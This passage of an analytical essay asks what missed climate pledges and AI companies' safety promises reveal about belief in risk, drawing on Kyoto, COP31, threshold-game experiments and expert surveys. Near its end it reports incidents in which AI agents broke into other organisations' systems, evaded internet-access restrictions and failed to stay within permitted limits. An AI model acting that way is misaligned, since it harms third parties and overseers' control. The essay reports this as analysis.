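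Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a country emitted 100 units in 1990, accepted a limit of 100 and now emits 65. It has 35 units to spare. If it sells 10 to a country that is 10 over its own limit, both comply without either changing its emissions. A perfect compliance record based on such trades would be poor evidence that anyone took the problem seriously. But 2.4 is slightly more than 2.2, so by these estimates hot air alone does not explain why the group as a whole met its target.

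The perfect compliance record also excludes the United States, which signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada, which ratified it but later withdrew. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the five-year commitment period ended.

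Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada avoided this by leaving the treaty. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying and complying would have cost about C$14 billion. The penalty could bind only countries that chose to remain, which is a serious weakness in a commitment meant to constrain governments. According to Shishlov and his colleagues, the group's surplus would have been about a billion tonnes a year smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part.

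Canada's case also shows that a government can doubt its own pledge without doubting the risk. Eddie Goldenberg, a senior adviser to Jean Chrétien, the prime minister who ratified the protocol, said in a 2007 speech that the government had ratified it partly to galvanise public opinion and had not been ready to carry it out at the time. If so, Chrétien's government made a promise it suspected Canada might miss, partly because it wanted Canadians to worry more about the climate. The Conservative government that withdrew had come to power in 2006 and had never supported the target.

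The Paris Agreement relies on publicity instead of penalties, and countries must report on their progress. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) uses the first round of these reports to examine whether the largest economies are keeping their pledges.

### Have the pledges changed anything?

Governments that miss their climate targets may still emit less than they would have without those targets. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from the 3–3.5°C that experts expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

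Growth in emissions has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year after that. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, the world would have emitted roughly 5 billion tonnes more in 2025.

Neither trend proves that the pledges worked. Part of the fall in projected warming comes from changes in how UNEP calculates it. In 2025, Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported a 0.3°C improvement, a third of which was due to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, so by its count progress stopped about five years ago.

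Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios projected at the time, and solar capacity seven times as fast. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). That is plausible, because governments that expected to need clean power paid for much of it when it was still expensive. But solar panels are now so cheap that many buyers would choose them even without a treaty.

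The strongest evidence is about individual policies. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations that compared emissions under a policy with an estimate of what they would have been without it. Electricity-sector policies reduced emissions by an average of 9%. Carbon taxes and emissions-trading schemes reduced them by 5–13%, varying widely with design and location.

These evaluations show that governments can cut emissions when they choose to, but not that filing a pledge led any government to make that choice. To show that, a researcher would have to find countries that adopted a policy they would not have adopted without a pledge. Global totals can't answer this question. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes and 124 increased theirs by a combined 7.2 billion, but nearly all of these countries had joined the same agreement.

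### COP31 in Antalya

The annual UN climate summit, COP31, met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Negotiators had drafted two political decisions, together called the Antalya Pact, to set a common direction for carrying out the Paris Agreement. The talks ran almost 50 hours past their scheduled end without agreement on either decision, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

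The main dispute was about naming fossil fuels. At the Dubai summit in 2023, governments had agreed to move away from them. The final draft in Antalya didn't repeat this, though it acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C and said countries should limit how far and for how long. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the EU also complained that the draft didn't address the implementation gap and relied too heavily on capturing carbon.

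Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the final pact at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out over a text that many developing countries would have accepted despite its weakness on finance. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to a mention of fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, said Saudi Arabia and Russia had opposed a separate draft on cutting emissions (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026).

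Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that countries adopted 46 other decisions. But they couldn't agree on guidance for what a national pledge should contain, and that item moves to the next summit. Common rules could make pledges much easier to compare. At present, one government promises to cut emissions from 2005 levels, another from a peak it hasn't specified, and a third relative to the size of its economy.

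The failure in Antalya is weak evidence about whether governments believe that warming is dangerous, because the reported arguments concerned fossil fuels, money and trade, and the disputed draft already included an admission that the world would overshoot 1.5°C. It does suggest that governments think the wording of such declarations matters, even though nobody can enforce them. Delegates would hardly have stayed two extra days to fight over a sentence if they had expected it to have no effect on later negotiations or on voters at home.

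### What a missed pledge shows about belief

A government can gain by leaving emissions cuts to other countries even if its ministers believe climate change is dangerous. A missed pledge is therefore weak evidence that they privately doubt the danger, and better evidence that they wanted credit for promising larger cuts than they were willing to pay for.

Even this reading overlooks that one government may make a promise and another may break it. Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement, Trump took it out, Biden took it back in and Trump took it out again. The country's position reversed three times without any of them having to change his mind. When a president who must leave office by 2029 promises a cut by 2035, he is partly predicting what his successors will do, and he may get that prediction wrong even if he sincerely believes in the danger.

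Governments also have much less control over emissions than BP's directors had over how much oil to pump. A government has to change the behaviour of power companies, drivers and farmers, and some of its emissions depend on the weather. UNEP estimates that global emissions fell by 0.1 billion tonnes in 2025, but the uncertainty in the total is 5.5 billion tonnes, so the fall may not be real. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, and a fall of about 0.5 billion tonnes in emissions from land use offset the rise. Land-use emissions fell partly because fewer forests burned than in 2024, which had nothing to do with ministers' beliefs.

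Governments' weak control over emissions only partly excuses missed pledges. If electricity policies reduce emissions by 9% on average, a government that never tried them, or repealed them, can't blame circumstances for the whole failure. The laws a government passes are better evidence of its beliefs than the resulting emissions, because it chooses the laws. They are especially informative when they impose burdens now and survive a rise in energy prices or a change of ministers.

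Near-term targets are more revealing than distant ones for the same reason. Every G20 member except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States has filed a target for 2035. But a tougher target for 2030 would have forced governments to act almost at once, and only Mexico adopted one in its latest plan.

At COP31, countries pledged about $50 million to the UN's Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries protect people from warming that is already happening. The fund is trying to raise at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Because the money goes to other countries, the small total mostly reveals how little donors count other people's losses (a low s). A government's spending on its own sea walls and flood defences would be a better guide to how likely it thinks the damage is, just as Shell's raised platform was a better guide to its beliefs than its lobbying.

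## Experiments and expert surveys on whether climate pledges are kept

When a government misses a climate pledge, its ministers may have privately doubted the danger. Economists can rule out this explanation in a laboratory game, because they create the danger themselves and tell every player how likely it is. If the players still give less than they pledged, they must have some other reason.

### Promises about a danger nobody doubts

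For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student received ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, plus €20 that they could lose but not spend. The €0.10 chips stood for ordinary emissions cuts and the €1 chips for removing carbon dioxide from the air, though the instructions didn't mention climate change.

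The ten players could keep their chips or give them to the group. Each player received €0.05 for every chip given by anyone in the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips in total, every player lost €15. Before giving anything, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

Ten groups played this basic version. In three other versions, with ten groups each, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. The wheel turned only after players had given their chips, but they knew that every value in the range was equally likely.

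| What the wheel chose | Chips proposed for the group | Chips pledged by its ten members | Chips given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, the students promised slightly more than the other groups but gave about half of what they had promised. Only four of those 20 groups gave more than 100 chips, which they needed to do to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The highest chance among the four was 20%, and all four suffered the loss after the wheel was spun.

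The stakes explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players each give 15 chips. The tenth can save €6 by giving nothing, but will then pay a €15 penalty and miss the €0.75 that their 15 chips would have paid them, a total loss of €15.75. Barrett and Dannenberg call a pledge self-committing if the person who made it gains by keeping it once others believe it. With a known threshold, a pledge of 15 chips meets that test, and 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged. The two groups that failed did so because one member in each gave far less than promised.

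If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the usual payment adds €0.05, so a player who gives a €1 chip gets back €0.20, while the ten players together get back €2. Each would finish with €30 if everyone gave everything and with about €16 if nobody gave anything, but each does better by keeping their €1 chips while the others give theirs. The players all face the same p and L in the inequality from the first section, and they hold back because each bears only a tenth of the loss (s).

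The students understood the danger. After playing, those facing an uncertain threshold estimated it at 151 to 153 chips on average, close to the true midpoint of 150. Their estimates of the loss were equally accurate.

When the threshold was known, about 70% of players said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would give or to build trust. When it was uncertain, most said they had pledged mainly to get others to give more (66% in one version and 56% in the other). Jean Chrétien's government had a similar aim when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol partly to galvanise Canadians. The players' pledges didn't work very well, because about two-thirds of the players in the uncertain-threshold groups had little or no trust that the others would give what they pledged. The theory of cheap talk predicts this when listeners know that a speaker has a reason to exaggerate.

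Whether cooperation collapses depends on how uncertain the threshold is. With the stakes in this game, a player who gives a €1 chip gets the money back on average only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, because each chip then lowers the risk by more than six percentage points. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested both sides of a similar dividing line and found that cooperation held when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

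According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players who face none. So the students who broke their pledges probably still gave more than they would have without the danger.

### What a review changes

The Paris Agreement requires countries to report their progress so that others can review it. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether this kind of scrutiny makes people keep their promises.

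In the experiment, 195 students played in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 each, 15 worth €1 each and, in most groups, another €19 that they could lose but not spend. Each chip given to the group paid every player €0.05. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose €20 per player. Every chip above 50 cut the probability of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips. In the groups with the extra €19, each player would take home €24 if everyone gave all their chips and €14.50 if nobody gave any.

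The players chose a target for the group, made individual pledges and then contributed chips in two rounds. In three of the four versions they also graded each other, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. A bad grade carried no penalty beyond some embarrassment.

In all four versions, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the average pledge. Groups graded at the end did best, facing an average 62% risk of the loss, compared with 84% for groups without grading. But the lower risk came from a 19% rise in contributions that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11), and the other two versions had no clear effect on contributions.

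Grading affected the students' promises more than their giving. In two of the three versions with grading, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher, and higher targets went with higher pledges. Players who graded at the end gave worse grades to people who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. That penalty was evidently too small to stop people from promising too much.

Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, enough for an even chance or better of avoiding the loss. Six gave 50 or fewer and were certain to suffer it. Those six groups had pledged an average of 75 chips each, so someone who read only the pledges might have expected them to do quite well. Their first-round contributions were a better guide, as their members gave 5.8 chips each while members of the successful groups gave 12.6. Some of that difference is automatic, because first-round chips count towards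 the total, but players who saw others hold back early also gave less in the second round.

Players also guessed how much the others would give, and earned €1 if they were right. Each extra chip a player expected from the others was associated with 0.77 more chips of their own, while each extra chip they had pledged was associated with only 0.31. These expectations about others are easy to overlook when inferring an actor's beliefs about risk from their conduct. A player who expects the group to finish well below 50 can't reduce the risk by giving one more chip (e is zero), so they may give nothing even if they are certain of the danger. A government that expects other countries to break their promises is in a similar position.

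Both experiments show that people can break pledges on a large scale without disbelieving in the risk, but they can't show how much of the gap between governments' pledges and emissions arises this way. The students were anonymous, played for a few tens of euros, and faced no consequences after the game. Governments deal with each other for decades and answer to voters, which may make them more careful with their promises. But there are nearly 200 governments, and free-riding generally gets worse as groups grow.

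### Which countries' pledges experts believe

In 2022, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked people who work on climate policy which pledges they believed. The OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* describes the sample as 829 negotiators and climate scientists from more than 150 countries. Respondents rated their own country's pledge and those of others on how credible they were and how ambitious they were given each country's economic strength.

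According to *Will Paris Succeed?*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, the experts considered Europe's pledges the most ambitious and the most credible of the nine they compared. China, Australia, South Africa and India came next. The United States and Brazil came last for credibility.

The researchers finished the survey in 2020, when Trump was president and the American pledge was four years old. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News that the American rating might have been a bit higher two years later. The experts' doubts look reasonable now that the United States has missed its 2025 target and left the agreement again.

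The quality of a country's government institutions, especially their ability to keep policy stable over many years, helped explain its rating, according to Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, a commentary by the research team. The country's wealth, dependence on fossil fuels and exposure to damage from warming made no significant difference. China and other non-democracies scored fairly well partly because the experts thought their administrations could carry out complicated policies, and partly because many of these countries had promised less.

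The team also found that experts rated the boldest pledges as the most credible. They argue that this disproves the common fear that governments in voluntary agreements will promise a great deal and intend to do little. That conclusion is too strong, because the same people rated both ambition and credibility. An expert who admires the European Union may score it highly on both, which would make the two scores rise together whatever the EU does. The 2012 game is also evidence against the conclusion, since the groups with an uncertain threshold proposed the most and gave the least.

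National loyalty may also have biased the experts' answers. In the 2016 experiment, students who graded at the end gave themselves an average of 2.4, while their peers gave them 3.6. The researchers promised the experts anonymity to reduce this bias, and it can't have been overwhelming, because the North Americans were the most pessimistic about their own countries' pledges.

Dannenberg, Victor and colleagues (2023) used responses from a similar group of more than 800 experts to study naming and shaming, in which critics publicly compare what countries have done about emissions. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% supported the practice and 57% expected it to substantially affect their own country's climate policy. The experts who expected the most from it tended to come from democracies with good institutions and a public worried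 about climate change. Naming and shaming may therefore work best on the governments that need it least, though Victor's team argue that even these governments can backslide on climate policy when energy prices rise.

The survey result is much more optimistic than that of the grading experiment. Both could be right, because a minister criticised in the newspapers may lose votes, while a student known only as player C loses nothing. But the survey measures experts' expectations, and many of these experts have spent their careers on a process that depends on publicity. Most also wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the United Nations to do the shaming. Earlier research has found those bodies ineffective at it, and Emily Carlton, a co-author of the study, said campaign groups and the media do it better.

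### Rating the net-zero targets

In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated net-zero targets directly instead of asking for opinions. They looked at whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had a plan to reach it, and whether current policies were already lowering emissions.

Only 12 of 35 net-zero policies were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate*. Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) reported that researchers had "lower" or "much lower" confidence in about 90% of the plans. China and the United States were both in the "lower" group.

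Rogelj and colleagues then recalculated future warming, counting only the targets in which they had high confidence. If countries continued with current policies and met those targets, the world would warm by 2.4°C by 2100, according to *Most nations get low marks on 'net-zero' climate* (2023), an AFP report. That is still far above the Paris goal.

The surveyed experts placed Australia, South Africa and India in the upper half of their list, but Rogelj and colleagues gave all three low ratings. Most of the disagreement is probably because the two studies assessed different promises. The experts judged pledges that mostly fall due by 2030, while the ratings cover net-zero targets, which in India's case is set for 2070. A government can be well on course to meet its 2030 pledge without having a serious plan for reaching net zero.

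The ratings also depend on the researchers' choice of criteria. It is reasonable to put more trust in a target backed by a law and a detailed plan, but someone still has to check whether such targets lead to larger cuts, and most of the targets are due around 2050.

### Testing the signs of a credible pledge

UNEP's 2026 projections allow a rough check on the experts. Of the five governments the experts trusted most, UNEP expects China, India and South Africa to meet their 2030 targets. It couldn't tell whether the EU would, and it didn't include Australia among the countries it expects to succeed. It also left out the two least trusted countries, one of which has abandoned its pledge. The experts did fairly well by this measure, but there are only seven cases, and most governments have rewritten their pledges since the survey. Being on track to meet a target also proves little when the target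 is as undemanding as Russia's or Türkiye's.

Making climate commitments legally binding has had mixed results. Kyoto's limits were binding, but Canada escaped them by giving a year's notice. American tax credits for wind and solar power were law until Congress and a new president ended them. A law makes a pledge more credible only if it is hard to repeal, which may be why the experts put so much weight on stable institutions. *The enduring credibility challenge of long-term global environmental policy* (2026), a literature review, identifies time inconsistency as a central problem for long-term promises: a government can sincerely plan to make a sacrifice in ten years and then be unwilling to make it when the time comes. Something similar happened with BP's output target.

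Early action is harder to fake than a law or a plan because the government has already made the sacrifice. The grading experiment supports this, because players who saw others give in the first round were more willing to give in the second. The equivalent for a real pledge would be closing coal plants or raising fuel taxes in the first years instead of scheduling most of the cuts for the 2040s.

The experiments give the strongest evidence that pledges are kept when those who make them gain by keeping them. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as others do. The students who knew the threshold kept their promises for a similar reason, so one could expect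 them to do so without knowing how much they cared about the group.

Experts from rich countries said their governments made and honoured pledges mainly because of climate change. Experts from most other countries, including the poorer ones most vulnerable to warming, cited cleaner air and economic growth as major reasons. These other benefits make a pledge more believable, but they reduce what an observer can learn from it about the government's beliefs about climate risk.

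## AI developers' safety promises and their conduct

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), but Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not. A post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, "but notably not Meta".

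Exxon's executives never warned the public like this about their own product, so if these companies' words and beliefs differ, the first possibility to check is that they say more than they believe. But the sentence gives no probability and commits nobody to anything. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at 50%. A warning about a very powerful product may also attract investors. The signatures suggest that the three men didn't want to dismiss the danger, but they are weak evidence of how likely the men thought it was.

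By late 2026 the leaders disagreed mainly about what to do. In September Amodei called for the industry to control the pace of AI progress, Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Fortune reported that Musk had said in July that rival companies should review each other's most advanced models before release, with government intervening only as a last resort. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Earlier in the year, Hassabis and Amodei had suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

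These statements cost little to make. Some of the companies have also made promises specific enough to check.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of making AI systems follow human intentions even when the systems are much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned of human extinction, admitted that it had no way to control such a system, and promised to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The promise looked like a costly signal because every AI company wants more compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

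OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20%. The team got its chips from a regular budget that managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

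Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. A shortage that began in November could be a result of office politics, while an earlier one would suggest that managers never planned to deliver.

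The sources were anonymous, and research teams generally want more chips. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

It is harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise as written. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it in the last year. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count chips that other teams used, although most readers would have assumed the chips were for the team it was announcing.

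The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this was 100 million chip-hours. A fifth of it, spread evenly over four years, is 5 million chip-hours a year. If the company's use grows to 500 million a year, it can keep its promise by using 1% of its computing power for alignment.

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety policies. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it would still allocate 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That category is much broader than controlling superintelligence and could include testing the next version of ChatGPT before launch. OpenAI could meet the broader target by relabelling work it would have done anyway,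 much as an oil company can meet a carbon-intensity target without selling less oil. Published figures for the chips it has used on each kind of research since July 2023 would show whether it has done this.

The refused requests are better evidence than the disputed percentage. They show that managers often chose other uses for chips over alignment research. The managers may have thought the danger small, or taken it seriously but found the chips too valuable to give up (a high c in the inequality). After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a third explanation, saying they wanted to put more effort into testing the models under development than into theoretical work on future ones. If they thought the team's research was unlikely to work, they doubted how much risk it would remove (e), not whether the risk existed. But that doesn't explain why they had promised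 the chips.

### Marks for keeping promises to the White House

Also in July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024, but xAI did not join.

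Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point when its documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

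OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Scores also differed widely from one promise to another, and often for reasons unrelated to how hard a company had tried:

| What the companies promised | Average score | What may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| To help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
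| To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Very little, since companies that offer rewards want people to know |
| To protect unreleased models from theft | 17% | Companies may keep their security methods secret, and some hardly develop models |
| To share safety information with governments | 13% | Only agreements that gave officials access to non-public information counted |

The researchers give the average score for theft protection as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because they also report that 11 companies scored zero and that none met all three requirements. The other five could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

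The scores measure what companies publish, which can understate or overstate what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can understate it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone.

A second problem, at least as serious, is that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, well within the period they covered. The rule is reasonable for vague commitments, which need a cutoff somewhere, but it means a company can get full marks for safety research even if it refused its researchers the chips they asked for.

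OpenAI did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which went only to Google and the smaller company Inflection. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, and such reports are also good advertising.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspect this gap reflects how the first group already did business. Measuring the effect of the promises would require scores for the same companies from before they signed.

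### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise than either of these. In September 2023 it published a safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out the safeguards required for models with particular dangerous capabilities. If a model became able to help make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. The policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements.

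In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which has no general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, governments and rival companies would be persuaded to act, but politicians had moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which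 judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if a careful company paused alone, the world could become less safe, because careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

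Anthropic's argument goes further than ExxonMobil's argument against cutting its own oil output, which put e at zero. Anthropic claims that e might be negative, in which case even a company certain of catastrophe should carry on. It may be right, but the argument is very convenient for a business that makes its money from new models. A company that thought the danger trivial would carry on too, so we can't tell from Anthropic's decision not to pause how serious it believes the danger is.

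Whether the argument is right depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If they would use it to catch up and then take fewer precautions, stopping alone does harm. If a pause by one leading company would embarrass the others or bring in regulators, it could reduce the risk. The students in the 2012 laboratory game mostly kept their pledges when they knew the threshold, but Anthropic says it can't tell when its models cross one.

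Anthropic kept some conditional promises in its policy. It says it will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. These promises are easier to judge than BP's output target, which came with no stated conditions. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

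Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views rather than the company's. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself so that it couldn't back out later. That impression was valuable to Anthropic, because people trust a promise to pause more than a promise to pause only if other developers do too.

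In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined whether Anthropic had broken its word. He noted that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made the commitments. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI were more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they wrote that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

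Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the warning signs for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, it later dropped the detailed tests that this required. A spokesperson replied that the company had a defined process for changing the policy and was rigorous about it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard to a model the same month. Anthropic says the relevant threats don't involve many insiders, which is plausible, but loosening a standard just before first applying it gives outsiders reason to be suspicious.

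The promise did have some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says it met the stricter standard "at reasonable costs". So the company kept the part of its promise that was easier to meet, and removed the harder part before a case arose in which it would have had to stop.

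### What the companies stopped in 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both it and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway.

| Company and date | What it stopped or withheld | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
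| Anthropic, August | Cyber tests by outsiders, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, with no end date | An agent had got round restrictions on internet access during training |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was allowed to do |

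OpenAI probably gave up less in its August pause than in its other one. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the August pause covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI could keep selling its existing products, and it began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A few weeks' delay matters in a race between companies, but it is a small sacrifice compared with the output that BP had promised to give up for a decade.

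The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. How much OpenAI gives up depends mostly on how long the pause lasts, and because the pause is open-ended, it could be as short as a week.

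Anthropic described its measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It paused particular training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, rather than all training. The pause therefore probably set the company back even less, though only Anthropic knows how much the pause delayed its next model.

Even a company that cared only about lawsuits and sales would have had good reason to stop its agents from attacking anyone else. Breaking into someone else's computers is illegal, and customers won't want software that might do it in their name. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies, according to Axios, and a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. Three of the four decisions came after a system had escaped its limits. They mainly show that companies respond to failures they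 can see, whereas the warning that leaders signed in 2023 was about a catastrophe that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence of concern. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to internal tests, and there is no report that the model had harmed anyone outside the company. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of what it expected might go wrong. Commercial motives could still explain the decision, since an agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product and OpenAI's reputation had already suffered that summer. To separate these motives, it would help to know whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that was equally profitable and reliable for customers but more dangerous to everyone else.

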